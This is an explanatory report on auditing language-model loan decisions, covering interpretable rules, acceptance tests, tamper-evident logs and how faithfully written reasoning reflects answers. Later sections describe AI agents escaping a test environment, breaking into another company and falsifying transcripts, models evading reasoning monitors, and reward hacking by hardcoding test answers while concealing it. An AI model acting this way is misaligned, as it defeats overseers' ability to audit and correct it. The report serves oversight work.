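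Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. The comparison shows more about secrecy than about complexity, since Rudin believes COMPAS would itself be interpretable if its owner published it.

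Broader evidence mostly supports Rudin for data like the lender's. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves prediction. *Transparent AI* (2025) cautions that the gap between simple and complex models may be larger for data with many dimensions or subtle patterns.

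Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable methods across 79 classification datasets. They found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best, so a lender would have to train several and compare them on its own data. The methods that search for the smallest model also took significantly longer to train. The results don't show what an organisation loses by giving up a black box, because the study compared interpretable methods only with one another.

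Rudin suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that a strict version of this rule, which puts the burden of proof on the deployer, would leave few black boxes in such decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A lender can put that requirement in a contract without waiting for a law, and would at least learn how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

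*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that imperfect explanations can still be useful. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the software highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to a changed input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly defends such explanations in scientific work, where the aim may be to understand a phenomenon more than the model.

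These replies are convincing for a radiologist, who wants the right diagnosis and can overrule the software, but less so for a refused applicant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and Raidl, 2022) argues that explanations produced after the fact are too ambiguous to achieve the law's transparency aims when the two sides have opposed interests. The lender chooses the method, and as the example with factors A, B and C shows, one reasonable method may attribute the refusal to the applicant's job and another to the postcode.

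### Letting the model read and a rule decide

Once extracted, the lender's four facts are the kind of structured data Rudin has in mind. The language model is most useful for reading the payslips and bank statements they come from. A lender could use it only for that and apply a fixed rule to make the decision, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 35 per cent of income or who has been in the job for less than six months. This applicant's debt payments are 37.5 per cent of income, so the lender would refuse the loan because of the debts. The applicant's eight months in the job meet the rule's minimum and don't affect the decision. The postcode doesn't affect it either, unless it influenced the extraction, and the lender can reduce that risk by keeping the postcode out of the extraction prompt.

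Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, point out that people can see where the boundary lies from an explicit rule but have to infer it from examples. An applicant can also check the extracted income against a payslip, which is much easier than checking how a model weighed it.

Extraction errors are the main danger, and a form with more entries is more likely to contain one. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries for a tool with more than 130 factors, over half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 per cent, for 130 entries and about 4 per cent for four facts. A short rule is therefore less exposed to bad extraction, and a lender should add a field only if it improves decisions by more than its errors harm them.

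The rule also misses anything it has no field for, such as that an applicant recently changed jobs because their employer moved abroad. The lender can pass unusual files to a person, but if many files are unusual, this design loses much of its advantage.

### Testing a deciding model from outside

If the language model makes the decision itself, it can take the employer's move into account. But the lender then has no formula to read and has to rely on reruns, which support claims only about the changes someone tried.

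Rerunning the system 20 times for each of four facts takes 80 runs per refusal, and testing combinations of facts would take more. Whether language models' stated reasons tend to pass such tests is an empirical question, and a lender choosing this design should plan for the possibility that its supplier's system fails.

### Leaving the decision to a person

A loan officer who decides with a model's advice can give reasons in ordinary language and take responsibility for them. But people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, and cite evidence that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards. An officer's note that eight months is a short time in a job may be no more faithful than the model's written reasoning, and an engineer can't test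 it by repeating the decision twenty times on the same file, as they could with the model.

The officer may also adopt the advice without questioning it. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations failed to reduce this automation bias and sometimes increased it. One practical remedy is for officers to record a provisional decision before they see the model's recommendation. The log would then show how often the advice changed the outcome, but not why.

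Having a person make the final decision may not take it outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions either. As Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### Whether a justification would be enough

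Górski thinks lenders should give applicants the facts, the relevant law and a chain of argument, as courts must for the parties to a case. Górski distinguishes the context of discovery, which covers how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, which covers the reasons that support it. Judges must justify their rulings, but nobody expects them to report the mental processes behind them. Górski therefore rejects the premise that applicants mainly need to know how the system reached its result, and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the law on paper while giving consumers nothing to act on.

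The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing. The explanation covers the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. In Górski's view, this right applies instead of Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring.

Górski is right that technical output makes a poor decision letter. In earlier research that Górski describes, software marked the passages that had most influenced how it classified a text. Prospective users, who were used to facts and arguments, were unsure what to make of the marked passages. A list of factor weights would probably help a refused applicant just as little.

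But the two lenders with identical logs could both justify their refusals by citing the debt payments, whatever their models had responded to. That would not meet the "actually applied" standard of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and it would weaken protection against discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress intended US credit notices partly to discourage discriminatory lending, and a notice can't do that if the creditor may give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

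The comparison with judges also leaves out appeals. A higher court can overturn a judgment because the judge's written reasons are inadequate, but few borrowers who are refused a loan have an equivalent form of appeal.

A lender should therefore require both that the stated reasons affected the outcome and that they are acceptable grounds under its policy and the law. The fixed-rule design can meet both requirements with one sentence, because the 35 per cent limit is both the cause of the refusal and the ground for it. With the other designs, the lender has to check each requirement separately.

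Górski suggests that a language model, supported by a layer of logical rules, could write the justifications, but acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. The lender would have to test these letters like any others. Prajescu and Confalonieri propose a more structured form, in which software sets out competing arguments and the rule that decides between them. This would give an applicant a specific step to challenge, but they list testing in judicial settings among the open challenges.

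### A sample acceptance rule

The lender can now replace "the system shall be explainable" with a requirement that a supplier can either meet or fail. This version covers only the accuracy of the reasons, for a pipeline in which a language model makes the decision based on four facts.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Each refusal letter names one or two facts. Changing the named facts to values typical of applicants whom the system only just approves, and nothing else, produces approval in at least 15 of 20 reruns. Changing any single unnamed fact in the same way does not. |
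| Sample | 300 refusals, drawn at random from the most recent three months |
| Threshold | No failures |
| Retest | After any change to the model, prompt, extraction step or credit policy; after a confirmed wrong letter; and at least once a year |

The check on unnamed facts catches a letter that gives the time in the job as the reason when a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal. The limit of two facts stops a supplier from passing the test by naming every fact, but it also means that a refusal that would take three changes to reverse counts as a failure unless the pipeline refers it to a person. The whole test takes 18,000 to 24,000 runs, depending on how many facts the letters name.

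If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 cases without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A lender that finds no failures in 300 cases can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year could still be sending up to about 100 wrong letters.

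A threshold of zero failures would often reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would pass only about 22 per cent of the time. The lender could instead allow one failure, but would need 473 cases to support the same 1 per cent bound.

Random variation between runs will also cause some false failures. If changing the named facts produces approval 90 per cent of the time, about 1 case in 90 will fall short of 15 approvals in 20, which means about three false failures in a sample of 300. Engineers should run any case that gets between 10 and 16 approvals another 200 times before counting it as a pass or a failure.

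The 1 per cent bound applies to refusals as a whole. If only 20 of the 300 came from one district, finding no failures among those 20 would bound the failure rate there no lower than about 14 per cent. A lender worried about postcodes should draw a separate sample of 300 refusals from each area that concerns it.

When the model changes, the earlier results are no longer evidence about the system in use, so the count restarts at zero. The lender can't add 100 clean cases from the new model to 200 from the old one. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require the supplier to announce every change in advance, because otherwise the lender may not know it needs to retest.

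## Keeping a record of what the system did

For the lender's acceptance test, an engineer draws 300 past refusals and reruns them, which is possible only if the lender stored the model's input for each one. A good record also lets a reviewer find a misread payslip or check which version of the credit policy applied, long after the staff involved have left. Most of this information is easy to capture while the pipeline runs but very hard to reconstruct later.

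### What to log for each decision

Each item in the log should help someone answer a question about the case later.

| Item | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Input documents | Did the pipeline use the papers the applicant actually sent? |
| Extracted facts | Did the extraction step misread anything? |
| Retrieved documents, as text | What did the credit policy say that day? |
| Full prompt | Which facts and instructions reached the model? |
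| Model version and settings | Can an engineer rerun the case on the same system? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the credit register return? |
| Written reasoning, marked as raw text or a summary | Does it contain a visible error, or a factor worth testing? |
| Model output | What did the model recommend before a rule or person intervened? |
| Rules applied | Did the model or a fixed rule produce the refusal? |
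| Human edits and approvals | Who changed or approved the outcome? |

The lender should log the model's reasoning effort setting along with its name, even when it accepts the default. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 Astra describes "reasoning effort" as a parameter that influences how much the model thinks about a task. A case that the model assessed at low effort might come out differently at high effort.

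The lender also needs a record of changes to the pipeline. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version and prompt template were in use and who approved them, but that information is scattered across configuration files, software records and emails.

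The design has three layers. The first captures automatic events, such as a changed prompt template, and human ones, such as an approval or a temporary waiver of a control. The second stores them in one sequence that nobody can alter unnoticed. The third lets auditors check the sequence and filter it by model or deployment. A shared identifier links the entries, so an investigator can trace a complaint to the approval of the version involved.

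### A log for the refused loan

For the invented loan, a short log might look like this.

| No. | Time | Event | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Application | Payslips, bank statement and form |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Extraction | Income €2,400; debt payments €900; 8 months in job; postcode; software version |
| 3 | 09:14:06 | Credit register lookup | The query, and the reply: debt payments €900 |
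| 4 | 09:14:06 | Prompt | Full text, with credit policy version 7 and the four facts |
| 5 | 09:14:07 | Model call | Model name and version; settings; deployment identifier |
| 6 | 09:14:19 | Written reasoning | Raw text: payments are 37.5 per cent of income; eight months is a short time in the job |
| 7 | 09:14:19 | Output | "Refuse" |
| 8 | 09:14:19 | Rule | Rule 3: if the model's output is "refuse", refuse the loan |
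| 9 | 09:14:20 | Human review | None before the decision |
| 10 | 09:15:00 | Letter | Reason given: short time in job |

Entry 8 shows that the fixed rule only passed on the model's output, so anyone looking for the cause of the refusal has to examine the model and its input. Without entry 9, a reader couldn't tell whether nobody reviewed the case or the software failed to record a review.

### Five conditions for an audit

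*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The conditions are meant for agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or making payments, but they also suit a loan pipeline.

| Condition | Auditor's question | How the loan log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Entry 3 records the lookup but not the reply |
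| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The model first answered "approve" in a format the software couldn't read, and the log keeps only the second attempt |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the system complied? | The policy requires an officer's approval, but the log has no field for one |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log shows a corrected income figure but not who corrected it |
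| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Under the third condition, a check has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the result is always the third, however many events the log holds. The lender should therefore write down the policies it will have to check and design the log's fields from them, because collecting more of the same entries won't supply the missing field.

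The framework is more convincing than the evidence for it so far. Nian and colleagues tested separate mechanisms with their own tools but did not audit a complete system. Their scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, which suggests that logging would rely on insecure software, but the scan did not measure the quality of any log. They also do not say how complete a record must be. Still, the conditions make a good checklist for buyers, and the "Auditability Card" restates them as questions that a supplier can answer on one page. The card adds a sixth question about what happens when logs are missing.

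### Making changes to the log detectable

The usual way to meet the integrity condition is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard hash called SHA-256 and build the chain as follows:

1. The software joins entry 1 to a fixed starting word, "GENESIS", and calculates the hash of the result.
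2. It joins entry 2 to the hash from entry 1 and calculates a new hash.
3. It repeats this for every entry, so that hash *n* = SHA-256(entry *n* + hash *n* − 1).

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the chain and compares it with the stored hashes. Suppose somebody deletes the postcode from the prompt in entry 4. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the auditor would see this:

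| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71c2 | 71c2 |
| 4 | e05b | 9ad4 |
| 5 | 2f88 | c613 |

The first mismatch is at entry 4, which is where the edit happened.

A hash chain alone doesn't protect the log from someone who can rewrite the whole file. That person can change entry 4 and quickly recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will pass the check. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures or an outside timestamping service for stronger protection. The lender could, for example, send its latest hash to an outside party every night. If anyone later changed an entry recorded before then, the recalculated hash wouldn't match the outside party's copy. The outside copy matters most in a dispute between the lender and an applicant, because a lender that holds its own signing key could sign a rewritten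 log.

Checking and recording tool calls adds little delay. In one test that Nian and colleagues report, software that checked each call against policy and wrote a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

If the model can act on other systems, the log must also be stored where the model cannot reach it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had mainly about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board to work with. The agents had looked for ways to falsify, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a grader would read them. METR found successful falsification, all of it small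 in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. A hash chain would not have caught anything the agents falsified before the software recorded it, because a hash chain only detects changes made after recording.

### Rerunning a logged case

Replay means sending a logged case through the system again. An engineer may do this to confirm that the system still behaves as it did, or to see whether changing one fact changes the outcome. Either way, the engineer should supply the stored documents and tool results, because the credit register may now return different figures.

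Even with identical inputs, the answer can differ between runs because the software picks each token partly at random. If the model refuses an applicant in 70 per cent of runs, a single rerun has a 30 per cent chance of approval, and an approval would not mean that the log was wrong. Only a batch of reruns can show how the model tends to treat the case.

Some users can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Chun and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own machine for the courtroom simulation and set the temperature to zero in their single-prompt comparisons to get repeatable output. Customers of hosted models may not have that option. Anthropic's recent Claude models accept only the default temperature, and since an October 2026 version of its interface, every model rejects requests that set a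 temperature, even the default.

The model may also have changed since the decision. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may continue to patch or retrain a model after a customer deploys it. The customer may not notice if the model's name in the log stays the same. A lender can check for changes by running a few reference cases 20 times each when the system goes live and repeating them every month. If a case led to 19 refusals in the first batch and only 9 in a later one, the lender should suspect a change, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 comparisons. A lender with an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the exact version it used.

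Cases with several steps are harder to replay on Claude. The model's encrypted reasoning is normally sent back to it with each new message so it can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a policy under which a request now returns an error if anything before that reasoning has changed. The policy applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic introduced it to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but it also affects testing. An engineer can't remove the postcode from the first message and keep the reasoning that followed. If the engineer drops the reasoning too, either change could be the cause of a different outcome. Rerunning the whole case from the beginning avoids this.

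On Fable 5.2 and some other models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If an outside auditor replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the system drops the reasoning without returning an error, so the auditor may not realise that the replay differs from the original.

### Duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

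The Digital Omnibus postponed all three articles along with the other high-risk duties, so they will not apply to credit assessment until 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already in use also applies to these articles. Six months is too short a target for a lender, because complaints can arrive later and other laws require longer retention. Colorado's new law, for instance, requires lenders to keep records for three years.

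The Act does not list prompts or written reasoning among the events to record. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go further in their report on managing the risks of agents, a companion to the Singapore Consensus, which is a statement of research priorities from an international group of AI experts. They make auditability one of ten principles and advise developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and "reasoning traces", which they say include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. They also advise deployers to protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts on them.

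The advice is not binding, and a log cannot satisfy one part of it. Software can record that it retrieved the credit policy, but not how much the policy influenced the refusal. If a supplier offers a log field called "influence of retrieved documents", the buyer should ask whether the field's contents come from an experiment or from the model's own account.

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence to keep.

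### When the log holds a summary of the reasoning

The lender in the example runs an open-weight model, so entry 6 contains the model's own text. With a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the entry would normally contain a summary or nothing readable.

Customers can easily miss that a system's logs may not contain the model's reasoning in readable form. McCanna, a blogger, opened the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to inspect the model's reasoning and found a 600-character encrypted signature and no text. McCanna advised readers to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

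Changing models can also change what a log records. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. A lender that upgraded could have kept filling the same "reasoning" field without noticing that it now held summaries written by a different model.

The model's text may misstate what led to the answer, and the summary may then misstate the text. Anthropic's documentation describes the summary as preserving the key ideas, but customers can't compare it with the original. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay in the Asimov's Addendum newsletter, notes that outsiders have few tools for checking how faithful these summaries are. If the loan model devoted one line of a long passage to the postcode, a summary could omit that line and still seem accurate to whoever designed the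 summary. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so customers billed for much more text than they receive can tell that the summary condensed a lot, but not what it omitted.

Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround, because several recent Claude models may refuse such requests.

An empty field is also ambiguous, because Claude can skip written reasoning on a simple request, or the customer's settings may hide it. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users complained that summaries they had requested were missing. A reply giving the company's position called this "known and expected" for its o3 models under certain conditions, particularly when requests included tools. Many pipelines use tools, so a lender could have gaps in the cases it most wants to review. The reply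 added that OpenAI had improved summaries for its GPT-5 models.

Before signing a contract, a buyer should run a realistic case through the whole pipeline and read the resulting log. The log should label each reasoning entry as raw text, a supplier's summary, hidden or absent.

### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to replay a case contains payslips, bank statements and the model's comments on them. That makes the log a target for theft, and keeping all this data can conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptive data instead of raw text where possible, but a lender that keeps only a hash of the prompt can't rerun the case.

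A compromise is to put hashes of the documents and prompts in the permanent chain and keep the originals in a separate store with stricter access and a deletion date. Deleting a payslip then leaves the chain intact. For short items such as a postcode, the software should add a random secret value before calculating the hash and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise, someone could hash every postcode in the country and find the match.

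### Why written reasoning is still worth keeping

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes the case for using a model's written reasoning, which an organisation might otherwise decide not to store because of these costs and doubts about its faithfulness. The forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that the text is not guaranteed to match the model's internal computation, but finds that in current models it is often meaningfully correlated with high-level reasoning. Reading it can reveal flawed reasoning before the system acts.

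The lender would benefit most from finding plain mistakes in the logged reasoning. If the text gives 2,400 euros as the applicant's annual income, a reviewer knows to check the extraction step and rerun the case. The Hugging Face incident suggests that written reasoning could also be useful for security. In a report on the incident, which Henry quotes, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though that monitoring was not running at the time.

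O'Keefe and Winter (2026) add a legal argument in *Suspicious Minds*, starting from the same incident and others like it in 2026. They argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. In a lending dispute, a passage that openly counted a postcode against an applicant would be good evidence that the lender needed to investigate, while a passage that didn't mention the postcode would be much weaker evidence in the lender's favour. The text is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out, and a lender that deletes it removes some of the evidence that could count against the lender.

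### What a complete log leaves unanswered

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails do not provide "causal explanation". In their mortgage example, the bank could use the trail to establish the model version, settings and approvals, but would still have to investigate why the customer received unsuitable advice.

If the lender had a rule that no prompt may contain a postcode, an auditor could check it by reading the logged prompts. To check a rule that no refusal may depend on a postcode, the auditor would also need results from rerunning applications with different postcodes, which the original log does not contain. The lender could add those results, but the longer log would still be a description of every step, which the GDPR does not accept as an explanation.

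## How a model's written reasoning relates to its answer

When a model generates the word "refuse", it can draw on both the prompt and its written reasoning through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. The postcode in the prompt can therefore still affect the answer directly, even after several pages of reasoning about the budget.

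Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by how information gets from the prompt to the answer. It can pass through the chain of thought or bypass it. They count reasoning as faithful when everything in the prompt that bears on the answer passes through the chain of thought.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues derive three properties from this definition. Sufficiency and necessity, which earlier applied to single facts such as the postcode, here describe the whole passage of reasoning.

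| Property | Formal condition | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer | Someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the refusal |
| Completeness | I(P; A given C) ≈ 0: after the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer | Learning the postcode as well doesn't improve the prediction |
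| Necessity | A depends causally on C | Altering the reasoning alters the decision |

Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if a passage ends with "so the application should fail", a reader can predict the answer from it, even if the model would have rejected the application without writing any reasoning.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the reasoning to a separate reference model and calculate the entropy of its prediction, a measure of uncertainty. If the reference model puts the probability of refusal at 95 per cent, the entropy is 0.29 bits. At 50 per cent it is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision.

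For completeness and necessity, they block part of the model's attention while it produces the answer. With invented figures, the results for the loan might be:

| What the answer can draw on | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Prompt and reasoning | 0.95 |
| Reasoning only | 0.60 |
| Prompt only | 0.90 |

They compare these probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

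- Effect of hiding the prompt = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.40) = 0.48 bits
- Effect of hiding the reasoning = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10) = 0.02 bits

Hiding the prompt makes a large difference, so the reasoning is incomplete. Hiding the reasoning makes almost none, so it is barely necessary.

Blocking attention to the prompt can still leave some of its influence in place. The model attended to the prompt when it computed its internal numbers for each reasoning token, so the numbers for an unrelated word such as "budget" could carry information about the postcode to the answer. The test would count this as influence through the text, although no reader could find it there.

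Jia and colleagues put more trust in gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in the numbers representing each token would affect the answer. They add up this sensitivity over the prompt and over the reasoning, and express each sum as a share of the total. A large share for the prompt suggests that the model bypassed the reasoning, though a long passage may gain part of its share by containing more tokens.

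The measures were checked on two open-weight models answering difficult science questions, using only cases where a planted hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the KL measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order. This is fairly weak support for the entropy and gradient measures, since a useless measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

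The measures also treat the passage as a single block. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that results for a whole chain of thought do not show how much the model relies on each step. A lender could learn that the reasoning affected the answer without learning whether the sentence about the eight months did.

### Reasoning that does the work, and reasoning that follows the decision

Some written reasoning is part of how the model computes its answer. Suppose a loan applicant repays 310, 240, 175, 95 and 80 euros a month on five debts. The model writes running totals of 550, 725, 820 and 900, then divides 900 by the applicant's monthly income of 2,400 to get 37.5 per cent. If an engineer changed 725 to 525 and let the model continue from there, it would probably get a total of 700 and a ratio of 29.2 per cent, and might then approve the loan.

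In other cases the model writes reasoning to fit an answer that the prompt has already settled. An engineer might find that the model refuses this applicant 19 times out of 20 with its reasoning switched off, and just as often with it on. If the text blames the eight months in one run, the debts in another and the income in a third, the stated ground probably isn't what produces the refusal. (It isn't proof, because the model might reach the same answer by a different route when it has no room to reason.)

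The two kinds can differ greatly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) puts the necessity of individual steps at 91 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics and 0.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, although these figures come from different models as well as different tasks.

Loan assessments probably mix the two. The model may need to write out the sums to get 37.5 per cent, but calling that figure "high" or "manageable" is a judgement, and the postcode could influence it. Once the model has written "high", it will probably refuse the loan. The postcode has then affected the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there.

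An engineer with an open-weight model can tell this apart from a postcode that bypasses the text by changing the postcode and rerunning the case in two ways:

| Rerun with a new postcode | If the postcode bypassed the text | If the postcode changed the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original reasoning | Approve | Refuse |
| Let the model write new reasoning | Approve | Approve |

The last column shows a limit of the scheme Jia and colleagues propose. The reasoning there could be sufficient, complete and necessary in their sense, because the postcode affects the decision only through the word "high". It would still be an incomplete explanation for the applicant, who would read that the debts were high and learn nothing about the postcode. The three properties establish that the model used the text, but not that the text names the factors that mattered.

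### Why harder tasks tend to leave more in the text

If a task needs more sequential steps than a model can carry out in one pass through its layers, the model has to write out some of the intermediate steps.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. Emmons and colleagues gave models tasks hard enough to require written steps and tested whether the models could hide what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. The models succeeded only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

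The evaluator METR reached a similar result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). In many hint tests, the clue gives the answer, so a model can use it without writing out any steps. METR made some clues hard to decode. When the models needed written steps to use a clue, those steps almost always showed that they had used it.

These results help someone checking how a model added up a year of bank transactions, but they help much less with checking whether a postcode influenced the decision. A model needs no intermediate steps to react to a postcode, and it could probably weigh all four facts in the loan case in a single pass. The written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about the arithmetic than about the judgement that followed, which a refused applicant is more likely to dispute.

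The argument also depends on how much a model can do in one pass, which developers can change. In early September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that runs the same layers several times before producing each token. More of the reasoning could then happen without appearing as text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

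OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of sequential computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than twice as long as in GPT-4. Lü (2026) adds in a Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI's New Model Caught in Loss-of-Control Dispute, Chief Scientist Responds*, that he accepted that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and getting harder, but denied that architectural changes were the cause. If the limit of twice GPT-4's depth holds, long calculations still have to go through the text. The findings of Emmons and colleagues and of METR would be weaker for a later model with many more loops, so a lender shouldn't assume that they still apply after it upgrades.

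### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts, including their reasoning, more likely. The score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was honest, so reasoning that conceals a shortcut earns the same reward as reasoning that discloses it if both lead to the same answer.

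In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small model, with a billion parameters, to do arithmetic from prompts that included a guess by "a Stanford professor". The guess was correct three times in four. Under ordinary training, the model's accuracy levelled off at around 75 per cent, about what it would get by always copying the guess. It followed wrong guesses more and more often, while the share of its reasoning that contained the guessed number stayed low.

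In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected answers into the program. The four-billion-parameter model eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. It almost never disclosed the cheating in its reasoning. In one example, the reasoning covered empty lists and error handling, but the program that followed was a table of memorised answers.

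A third model trained on ordinary mathematics without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model's reasoning was less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed the longer it had trained. Unacknowledged reliance on hints can therefore increase even when training includes none.

The researchers also tried changing how the model learns from each attempt, without changing the reward. Their most consistent method, "CoT Gradient", lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. In the mathematics experiment, it did not affect accuracy on problems without hints. The model still followed wrong hints about as often as before, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90 per cent of those cases. In the program-repair experiment, the models still cheated, but usually showed the table of answers in their reasoning.

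All these models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues say that larger ones need testing. The arithmetic measure is also crude, because it counts any reasoning that contains the guessed number. Since most guesses were correct, it would often count genuine calculations too. A separate check is more convincing. The researchers changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning, and found that ordinary training made the answer depend increasingly on the prompt.

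Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that rewarding only results can distort a model's reasoning even though nobody grades the reasoning itself. Baum analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose breaking the rule earns 10 points, the monitor catches one violation in five and the penalty is 30 points. The expected score is 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so if following the rule earns only 2 points, training favours the violation. Training then also reinforces reasoning that leads the model to break the rule. The argument is theoretical, and how strongly it applies to a loan model depends on what its developer rewarded.

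### Google's accidental penalty

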